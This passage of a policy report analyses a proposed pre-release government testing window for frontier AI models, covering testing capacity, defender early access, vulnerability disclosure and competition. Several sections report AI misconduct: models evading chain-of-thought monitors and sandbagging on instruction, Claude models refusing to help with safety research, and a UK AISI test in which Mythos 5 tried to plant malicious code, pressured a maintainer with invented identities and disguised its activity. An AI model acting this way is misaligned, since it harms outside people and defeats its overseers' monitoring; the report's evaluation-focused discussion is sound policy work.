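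UK AISI, for example, ran short of time when testing Astra. It wanted to find out how well people could monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. It found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing anything out. UK AISI rated the hardest problems Astra could reliably attempt this way at about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra also obeyed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain 93% of the time, up from 48%. Both abilities could help a model hide what it was doing.

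However, UK AISI did not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and it warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It could therefore say that Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring, but not whether Astra could do so in practice. The unfinished tests would have been more useful to anyone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised.

Ninety days would allow about 12 weekly rounds of attack and repair, much like the 2025 campaign. Testers could try many more techniques, and developers would have time to retrain a classifier and have it checked. The extra time would add very little to benchmark testing, which takes only a few days.

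A longer window would also need more testers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6. If the government had tested each model for 90 days before release, and the releases had still been 56 days apart, testers would have had both models at once for 34 days, along with any models Anthropic and Google had sent.

### What a clean result leaves open

A successful attack proves that a model can do something, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a different prompt, a longer attempt or a better tool might have worked. OpenAI therefore describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

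A model could also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To see whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to answer some questions wrongly and hide this from a system monitoring its chain of thought. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, whereas it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a set of programming tasks, it caught none of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it did.

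Models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently from how they would with real users. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but they can't be sure that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it.

Test results also apply only to the version tested. Under its standard protections, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% under the looser settings that OpenAI offers to approved defenders. A tester who saw only the standard version would learn very little about what an approved user, or someone who stole that user's password, could do.

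Developers also keep changing their products after launch. On 29 September, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents may create risks that a chatbot running on the same model doesn't. The June order covers models, and it doesn't clearly require a new review when a developer builds a new product on an existing model.

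The window also starts too late to catch dangerous use inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that a model could take harmful, unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. It also required Astra to pass alignment tests before using it internally as a coding agent, and restricted access for an initial period. These precautions were sensible but voluntary. Under the August framework, officials encourage developers to share versions close to public release, and by then a company may have been using the model for weeks.

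### Risks outside the cyber benchmark

The order's benchmark concerns hacking, so it doesn't test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of the public evidence on Astra's biological risks comes from OpenAI and the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but not as able to help experts create highly dangerous new ones. SecureBio tested versions with and without safeguards before release. The version with safeguards refused 83% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI can run its own biological tests, but nothing guarantees that it will do so within the 30 days.

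A test of hacking ability cannot detect loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people using it, because that danger also depends on what the model chooses to do. UK AISI has developed tests for it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four frontier models, including a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the Opus version and another Claude model often refused to take part in the research, so there were fewer chances to see whether they would sabotage it.

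Results on Astra show why one set of these tests isn't enough. On the day Astra was released, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Twenty-five days later, UK AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be true, because the tests covered different situations. But customers were already using Astra when the second result came out, and the government's hacking benchmark was not designed to detect this behaviour.

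### CAISI's staff and the NSA's lead

CAISI has some very capable researchers. To break into ChatGPT Agent, they needed to understand both ordinary software security and the weaknesses of AI systems, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes the centre as having recruited for that combination. But the amount of work is a problem. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each model needed a full 30-day campaign, a single team testing them one at a time would need 90 days. OpenAI's two models may need less work, since the company described them in an appendix to Astra's system card, but a team would still struggle to finish all three in a month.

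CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is also small for this work. OpenAI's automated safeguard tests used 200,000 hours of computing, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. This one part of the tests on one model would take 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Developers can provide the computing, as Anthropic promised to do in June, but the testers then depend on the company they are testing.

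The order tries to address the wider skills shortage by recruiting more cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force, a federal hiring programme. The programme had brought in only ten people when Trump signed the order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The NSA is a natural choice to lead tests of models' hacking ability because it has far more people who know how to break into computers. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, even though most of the scheme is voluntary. This is true of the benchmark, which the NSA must help build whether or not developers cooperate, but the agency can't test a model without access to it.

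The main drawback of having the NSA in the lead is secrecy. In August the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta. Secrecy protects attack methods, but it also prevents outside researchers from spotting mistakes in the tests. It may also slow repairs, because a developer's engineers need clearance to read a classified report. CAISI could have offset this by publishing unclassified work, but it had stopped publishing research by the end of June. Some of its findings can still come out through its British counterpart, UK AISI. In July, UK AISI published the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

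### The request to test before the British

The American and British governments used to test models together. In late 2024, their institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The September 2026 request that OpenAI and Anthropic let US authorities test models first replaces joint testing with sequential testing.

The request concerned the models that launched on 22 September. Kelly wrote that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. A senior US official told Politico that putting American testers first had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, UK AISI was still able to test Astra, whose system card included British results on launch day. Having to test after the Americans could explain why UK AISI ran short of time on that model, but OpenAI did not give a reason.

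Testing after the US could leave UK AISI with very little time. In the hypothetical timetable, the US review ends on 19 February 2027 and the model is released to the public on 4 March. UK AISI would have 13 days, one day less than the short window that industry wanted. If the developer launched on the day the US review ended, UK AISI would have no time before release. It could still test the public version as a customer, but it would lose the special access that made its 2025 work on OpenAI's safeguards productive.

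A second tester is useful mainly because it makes different mistakes. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a particular serious flaw, one team alone would miss it 40% of the time, while two teams whose chances were independent would both miss it 16% of the time. Real teams share some methods and blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. But UK AISI tests for loss of control, a danger that the American benchmark leaves out, and publishes many of its results.

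The US government has some reasons for wanting to test first. An early test may reveal weaknesses in American systems that officials may want to fix before telling even a close ally. Sharing an unreleased model with another organisation also creates another place it could be stolen from. These reasons justify tight security and perhaps a head start of a few days, but they don't justify making UK AISI wait until the review ends, especially when UK AISI is the better-funded tester.

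### When UK AISI's test attacked outsiders

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's own tests went badly wrong. It involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already reached customers. But UK AISI had versions that customers could not get, with filters against cyber misuse switched off, much as testers would have during a pre-release window.

UK AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, and gave the models internet access so they could download tools. In 10 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the real internet. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

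In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

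A human maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. But nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then shut down all the runs within an hour.

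UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Mistakes in the instructions for some runs made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. Testers also had not told the model to stay away from real people, because they assumed its training made this unnecessary. But the mistakes do not fully explain the behavior, which sometimes occurred even when the model had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

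UK AISI also could not say for certain in its report when the model knew it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The institute's early analysis was mixed. A model that thought it was in a simulation would be less worrying, but it could do just as much harm to outsiders.

Similar incidents have happened outside UK AISI. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs and at first found three in which Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left the test systems connected to the internet. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the internet during tests at Irregular that were supposed to be isolated. The tests were too different for a fair comparison between Anthropic's rate of three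 in 141,006 and UK AISI's far higher rate of ten in 122. UK AISI had also turned on internet access deliberately.

UK AISI is adding tighter network controls, live monitoring that can block a model's actions, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. These precautions will make future tests safer but take time. If they added two days to set-up in the 30-day plan, testers would have two fewer days for other steps. Stricter limits on internet access may also make a model look less capable than it would be when used by a real attacker, who would not impose them.

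US testers will face the same risk, perhaps with stronger models that have had less testing. The order's terms of access, as published in the Federal Register, do not clearly cover harm a model might cause to people outside the test. UK AISI notified GitHub, where the model had posted its code, and published an account of what had gone wrong. The order does not require US testers to do either.

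## Early access for defenders and other chosen partners

A window could also make people safer by giving defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws, which was the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. This helps only if the fixes are installed on the computers that attackers would otherwise break into.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

When a model reports a possible flaw, someone has to check that it is real and that nobody has reported it already. The finder then tells the software's maintainers, who write a patch, test it and release it. Any other companies that have built the same code into their products have to release updates too. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the update.

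People who find a software flaw normally keep the details secret at first. According to Anthropic, the industry convention is to publish them after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. But attackers can often work out the flaw from the patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Hackers can now use AI to write an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the security firm Mandiant that patches arrive an average of seven days after attacks.

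In May 2026 Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. In the hypothetical timetable for the US window, trusted partners get the model on 19 February 2027 and the public gets it on 4 March. If a partner found and reported a serious flaw on its first day with the model, the patch would typically come out on 5 March, a day after the public release. The public version's safeguards would slow attackers, but users would only just be starting to install the patch. Research by Moody's, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026, found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

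Government testers could give defenders more time than the partners could, because they get this model earlier, on 20 January. If they found the same flaw on their first day and told the maintainer, the patch would be ready on 3 February, 29 days before the public release. The 30-day government-only stage could help defenders a good deal, but only if officials pass on what they find, which the published order does not clearly require. Testers also tend to attack a few targets to measure the model's ability, whereas a maintainer would scan all of its own code.

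Early access mainly speeds up finding flaws. It can also speed up repairs, since many Glasswing partners use the model to write patches. It does very little to speed up the installation of patches, which depends on thousands of organisations that never get access to the model.

### What Project Glasswing achieved

The programme's best results came from companies that fixed their own software. By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Mozilla controls both the code and the system that delivers updates to users, so it could act on the findings quickly.

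Exclusive access was not the only reason for these results. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explained that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Anyone can read and reuse Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The totals on 2 November were as follows:

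| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the rows do not form a simple sequence. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic calls human review the limiting step and warns that users may not have installed the patches.

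VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, reached a much harsher verdict. Its review counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck's count of fixes is lower than the dashboard's because VulnCheck used the status column in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard also counts 412 patched flaws that the ledger does not mark as fixed. It also notes that neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

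The difference matters most for the recent trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported only 15 new fixes between 8 September and 2 November. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that Anthropic's dashboard had shown 421 patched flaws in September, so by that count maintainers patched 208 more over the same period. Even then, patching was much slower than discovery, because Anthropic's models found 11,813 more possible flaws in those eight weeks, or about 57 for every patch.

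Many of the unpatched flaws may not be very dangerous. Among flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. Maintainers still have to read the reports, however, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

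Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that maintainers used their head start to patch the flaws before attackers found them. The figure can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited without Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic would not release enough detail for outsiders to check its account.

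Some evidence also suggests that the head start was short. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, and maintainers had already patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates may be Anthropic's own repeated reports, but attackers could also have found any flaws that other researchers found.

In October, Anthropic changed its approach to the backlog by inviting maintainers to request free scans of their projects (*An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers who are ready for reports can now get them faster, but they have to do more of the checking themselves.

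### The PHP patches of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). The researchers found the flaws before any known attack, which is what supporters of a head start for defenders hope will happen.

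Word of the flaws then leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would move faster than the fixes, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass attacks by then.

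A longer trusted-partner stage might have uncovered the flaws sooner, but it would not have updated any websites. Site owners had at most five days between the patch and the first successful attacks. Large organisations with staff on call could use those days to install the fix or restrict their sites, but a small clinic whose website is run by a part-time contractor might not have heard about the problem.

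### The Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 also set up a clearinghouse to collect reports of flaws, remove duplicates and help get the serious ones fixed. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. The Treasury Department hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

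A good clearinghouse could help with the steps that early access doesn't. Stenberg, for example, might get one checked report about a flaw in curl instead of four unchecked ones. Officials also know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they could tell a water company which of 50 patches to install first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that telling people about a flaw and how to respond was "a really important role for the government".

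But the clearinghouse coordinates repairs and can't require them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing flaws, doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts and warned that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she added that a central office can't set one patching sequence that suits a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

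The Treasury's leading role is another weakness. The department may have got the job because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but it has little experience handling software flaws. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology told CIO Dive that neither AI nor cybersecurity was one of its core competencies. Banks may also hesitate to report flaws to an arm of the government that oversees them. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a lawyer's warning that submitting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

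The private sector already had three similar projects: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that decentralised reporting works better than a state clearinghouse and cites Glasswing as a model. Glasswing only partly supports that argument, because it shows that private companies can find flaws without a government office, but its backlog shows that they haven't solved how to get those flaws fixed.

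A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the clearinghouse would add. Moussouris urged the government to measure how long patches took before and after Gold Eagle began. That would be a much better test than counting the reports received, because AI has made reports very easy to produce.

### Who becomes a partner

At first, developers chose the partners. Anthropic began with about 50 organisations and added roughly 150 more in June 2026, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a rough criterion, that a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic was choosing among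 potential customers, so the process was not neutral, but outsiders could at least see its aim.

By July the government had taken over much of the decision about which partners got early access. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, sources expected future programmes to need explicit government approval for each partner, with the White House using the clearinghouse to decide who got access. The government's withheld emails about partners fit this account. In October Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

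Officials have information that developers lack. They may know that foreign hackers are inside a particular pipeline company's network, or that an applicant has a history of leaks. But because there are no public criteria, it is hard for an organisation to apply, or to object if officials leave it out.

#### Hospitals and small firms

A rural hospital would struggle to use a covered model. It can't rewrite the software in its scanners, and it may not have anyone who could check the model's findings. It would benefit more if the scanners' manufacturer had early access and then helped it install the patch. A public rule that gave priority to suppliers with many vulnerable customers would therefore help hospitals more than giving a few of them early access.

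Partner names come from developers' customer lists, so officials may never have considered a small software firm that was not already a customer. Yet a two-person project can matter more to security than a large bank if the bank's systems depend on the project's code. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, warned that the government may ask partners for sensitive information and a continuing relationship, which a large company can negotiate more easily than a small one.

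#### Foreign allies

Software used in one country may be maintained in another. American companies and agencies use curl, but Stenberg, the person best placed to fix a flaw in it, lives in Sweden. He would be excluded if the government limited early access to Americans. Anthropic expanded early access abroad in June, but the export controls barred foreigners from Mythos 5 ten days later.

Reddy, writing from India in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes partner status as a competitive asset and argues that the order adds to uncertainty about which countries will get frontier models. An ally could reasonably respond by funding its own models or buying open-weight ones from China. There are real security reasons to exclude some foreign organisations, but they apply less to a Swedish volunteer than to a company that must share its discoveries with a hostile government.

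#### Political rivals

There is no public evidence that officials have refused anyone early access for political reasons, but this is hard to check because the lists are secret. The government's dispute with Anthropic might well lead a company that has criticised the president, or a city government run by the opposing party, to wonder why it is missing from a list. Published criteria would also protect officials, who could show that a refusal followed a rule. The schemes for accrediting secure products offer some models.

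### What earlier embargoes predict

Security researchers have long used embargoes, in which they tell selected companies about a flaw before telling the public, on condition that the companies keep it secret. A trusted-partner stage is similar, except that partners receive a tool for finding thousands of flaws rather than the details of one.

A well-known embargo concerned Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processor chips that could let a malicious program read another program's secrets, such as passwords. Google researchers began telling chipmakers on 1 June 2017. Intel and others then told large technology companies, which spent months preparing fixes. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but observers noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system developed in public. Press reports forced the companies to disclose the flaws on 3 January, 216 days after the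 first warning.

The large cloud companies were mostly ready, but smaller ones had to improvise, and the developers of OpenBSD complained that they had no warning. The US government's computer emergency team learned of the flaws from the public announcement, according to Intel's reply to questions from Congress. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some Chinese technology companies, including Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the government. Intel had chosen to warn the companies it needed for the repair, which made commercial sense but left out many people whose security depended on the repair.

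Long preparation did not guarantee good patches either. On 22 January Intel asked customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly. Most flaws take far less work to patch than these did, but if seven months was too short for Intel, a 13-day trusted-partner stage would be far too short for the hardest repairs.

#### Leaks from trusted companies

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security firms, under embargo, details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that they can prepare their antivirus tools and firewalls. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online.

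A more serious case followed in July 2025, when hackers attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside organisations. Microsoft saw the first attempts on 7 July, a day before it released its first patches and about two weeks after it began telling programme members about the flaws. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak, because a researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft later stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, and now gives them a written description when the patch comes out.

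A developer can't simply admit every partner who would benefit, because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of partners. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 1% chance of leaking something important during an embargo, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 39% with 50 partners and about 87% with 200, which is roughly the size of Glasswing after June.

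A developer can cancel a stolen password for a model on its servers once it notices the theft, but nobody can cancel a leaked description of an unpatched flaw, which may fit in an email. Partners therefore need to protect their lists of findings at least as carefully as their access to the model. The same applies to the clearinghouse, which Moussouris called a potential "bug jackpot" for hackers.

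### An agency that defends and attacks

The NSA's two jobs, foreign spying and protecting American systems, conflict when it finds a flaw in software that both American hospitals and foreign ministries use. It can tell the software's maker and lose a way to spy on those ministries, or keep quiet and leave Americans exposed.

The Washington Post reported that the NSA used EternalBlue, an attack on a flaw in Windows, for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and on 12 May hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files and demanded payment. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts, according to the UK's National Audit Office. The NSA's secrecy delayed the patch by years, but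 the hospitals also had 59 days to install it before the attack.

Secrecy also has benefits, because the NSA can use an undisclosed flaw to learn about a planned attack or a weapons programme. The public rarely hears about these successes. The agency also reports some serious flaws. In January 2020, for example, it reported one that let attackers forge the certificates Windows uses to decide which software to trust.

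#### How the government decides

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it for review, and representatives of ten departments and agencies discuss how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. If they can't agree, they vote. They review any flaw they keep secret at least once a year. The NSA, which has a strong interest in the outcome, acts as the secretariat.

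The process was designed for a small number of flaws. The government disclosed 39 through it in 2023, according to an official report that the journalist Kim Zetter described in 2025. The report did not include the number the government withheld. Anthropic's models led to 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers in about a year. Ten agencies could not seriously discuss each of several thousand flaws in a month, so the result during a window would depend on what happens to flaws by default.

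There is a good argument for disclosing flaws by default. If an NSA tester uses a new model to find a flaw in January, anyone who gets the same model in March may find it too, especially if they can get around its safeguards. When the model is released, on a date the government already knows, the flaw loses much of its value for spying and becomes much more dangerous to Americans. The main counterargument is that even a few weeks of exclusive access could be very useful to an intelligence agency in a crisis.

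The public does not know how the NSA uses models during the window. CPO Magazine mentioned reports that the NSA and CISA had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks, which is a defensive use.

#### China's reporting rule

China has settled the conflict in the state's favour. Since September 2021, companies that make or sell network products there have had to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also restricts researchers' freedom to publish details before a patch exists, or to share them with foreigners other than the product's maker.

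*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how flaw reports sent to the ministry reach bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, which conducts foreign espionage. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. The government also punished Alibaba's cloud business for slow reporting by suspending a partnership with it in December 2021. A researcher there had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it before the company told the ministry.

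The US and Chinese governments both collect unpatched flaws while running agencies that could exploit them. The American clearinghouse is voluntary, and the US process gives civilian departments a vote, but foreign companies may not find these differences very reassuring if they can't see how that process works. China's rule also gives the US a sound reason to screen partners, because a company with products in China might have to report the flaws it finds to Beijing within two days.

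#### Proposed safeguards

The most ambitious proposal is to separate the NSA's attack and defence work. In 2013, a panel that President Barack Obama appointed recommended that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency, and that the government disclose unknown flaws except in rare cases. The NSA instead merged its attack and defence directorates in 2016, although it created a new cybersecurity directorate three years later. Congress did not pass the PATCH Act, a 2017 bill that would have put the disclosure process into law and made the Department of Homeland Security its chair.

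A narrower version would suit the pre-release window better. CISA or CAISI, neither of which is an intelligence agency, could receive every software flaw that government testers find with an unreleased model and report it to the software's maker within a week. The NSA could ask for an exception, but a senior official outside the agency would have to approve it, and it would expire before the model's public release. The government could publish the number of exceptions each year without describing the flaws.

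Developers negotiate the terms of access, so they could ask for some of this themselves. But the disclosure charter allows agreements with private companies to limit what the government discloses, so a carelessly drafted confidentiality clause could stop testers from warning the makers of vulnerable software. A developer that wants its model to help defenders should have the clause cover the model's secrets but not the flaws the model finds in other people's products.

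## How a window changes competition between developers

A developer that waits 30 days to release a model loses about a month of sales. Whether it also falls behind its rivals depends on how long they have to wait.

### What a delay costs

When a window delays a model's public release, the developer loses the extra sales it would have made with the new model during the delay. If a rival does not have to wait, the developer's lead over that rival also shrinks by the length of the delay. A 30-day delay would take half of a 60-day lead.

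The two losses overlap, so adding them up in dollars would count some days twice. Measuring the lead separately is still useful because days in the lead are worth more than other days. A developer with the best model can charge more for it, and a company choosing a supplier for the next year may well choose the leader.

If the leading developer and its rival wait equally long, the lead doesn't change, but both postpone some sales and their customers use older models for longer. If the leader waits longer than its rival, its lead shrinks by the difference, and the rival moves ahead if that difference is greater than the original lead.

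A short window can change which developer leads if it applies to only one of them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. A month later, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the two models shared first place on the general ability index kept by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. OpenAI had therefore reached that level 19 days before Anthropic. If officials had held both models for another 30 days, that lead would not have changed. If they had held only Astra, it would have come out on 3 October, 11 days after Claude Opus 5.5.

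### How long the leads are

Leads among the top closed developers are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since another model displaced it in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leading model has held first place for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, put the average at 41 days.

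Leads over open-weight models are longer. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. By this measure, on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

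The gap in hacking ability is even wider. Barry estimated it at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), using GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave 4 to 7 months for two slightly older Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The table shows how much of each lead a delay would remove if the rival did not have to wait. The 43-day column uses the time from government access to public release in the hypothetical timetable for January to March 2027. "All" means the rival would catch up or move ahead.

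| Rival that does not wait | Lead | 14 days | 30 days | 43 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another closed developer | 49 days | 29% | 61% | 88% | All |
| Best open-weight model | 93 days | 15% | 32% | 46% | 97% |
| Best American open-weight model | 177 days | 8% | 17% | 24% | 51% |
| Best open-weight model at hacking | About 200 days | 7% | 15% | 22% | 45% |

A 30-day delay therefore removes about a third of the general lead over open-weight models and about a seventh of the lead in hacking. The general figure is the better guide to lost business because most customers do not buy models for hacking. The 90-day window in the May draft would have removed almost the whole general lead, so the argument over the window's length mattered a good deal to developers.

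These leads are rough estimates. Raschka's 93-day lead shrinks to 64 days if measured to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot had already begun selling access to the model on 23 October, only 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi matched (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A 30-day window would equal 58% of that 52-day lead.

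The choice of benchmark matters too. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave Kimi 55 points on a different index, ahead of Fable 5.1, Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all on 53, and behind only Opus 5.5, on 58. Opus 5.5 had been out for 31 days when Kimi was released, so another 30-day hold would have brought it out just one day before its cheaper Chinese rival.

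Some of the measured leads may also already reflect past delays. For example, if the government had held Fable 5.1 for 30 days before launch, Anthropic's lead over Kimi without that hold would have been 123 days, and the window would have taken 24% of it rather than 32%. Ergo's 177-day figure starts at Fable 5's first launch and includes the 19 days when export controls kept the model off the market.

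### What the calculation assumes

In the table, the whole window counts as added delay. A developer that would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own tests anyway is delayed by only ten days, or about 11% of its lead over Kimi.

It also assumes that the rival's progress doesn't depend on the delayed model. This may be wrong for rivals that use distillation, training their models on another model's answers. If Moonshot trains Kimi partly on Claude's answers, delaying Claude also slows Kimi, and Anthropic loses less than 30 days of its lead. Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect is.

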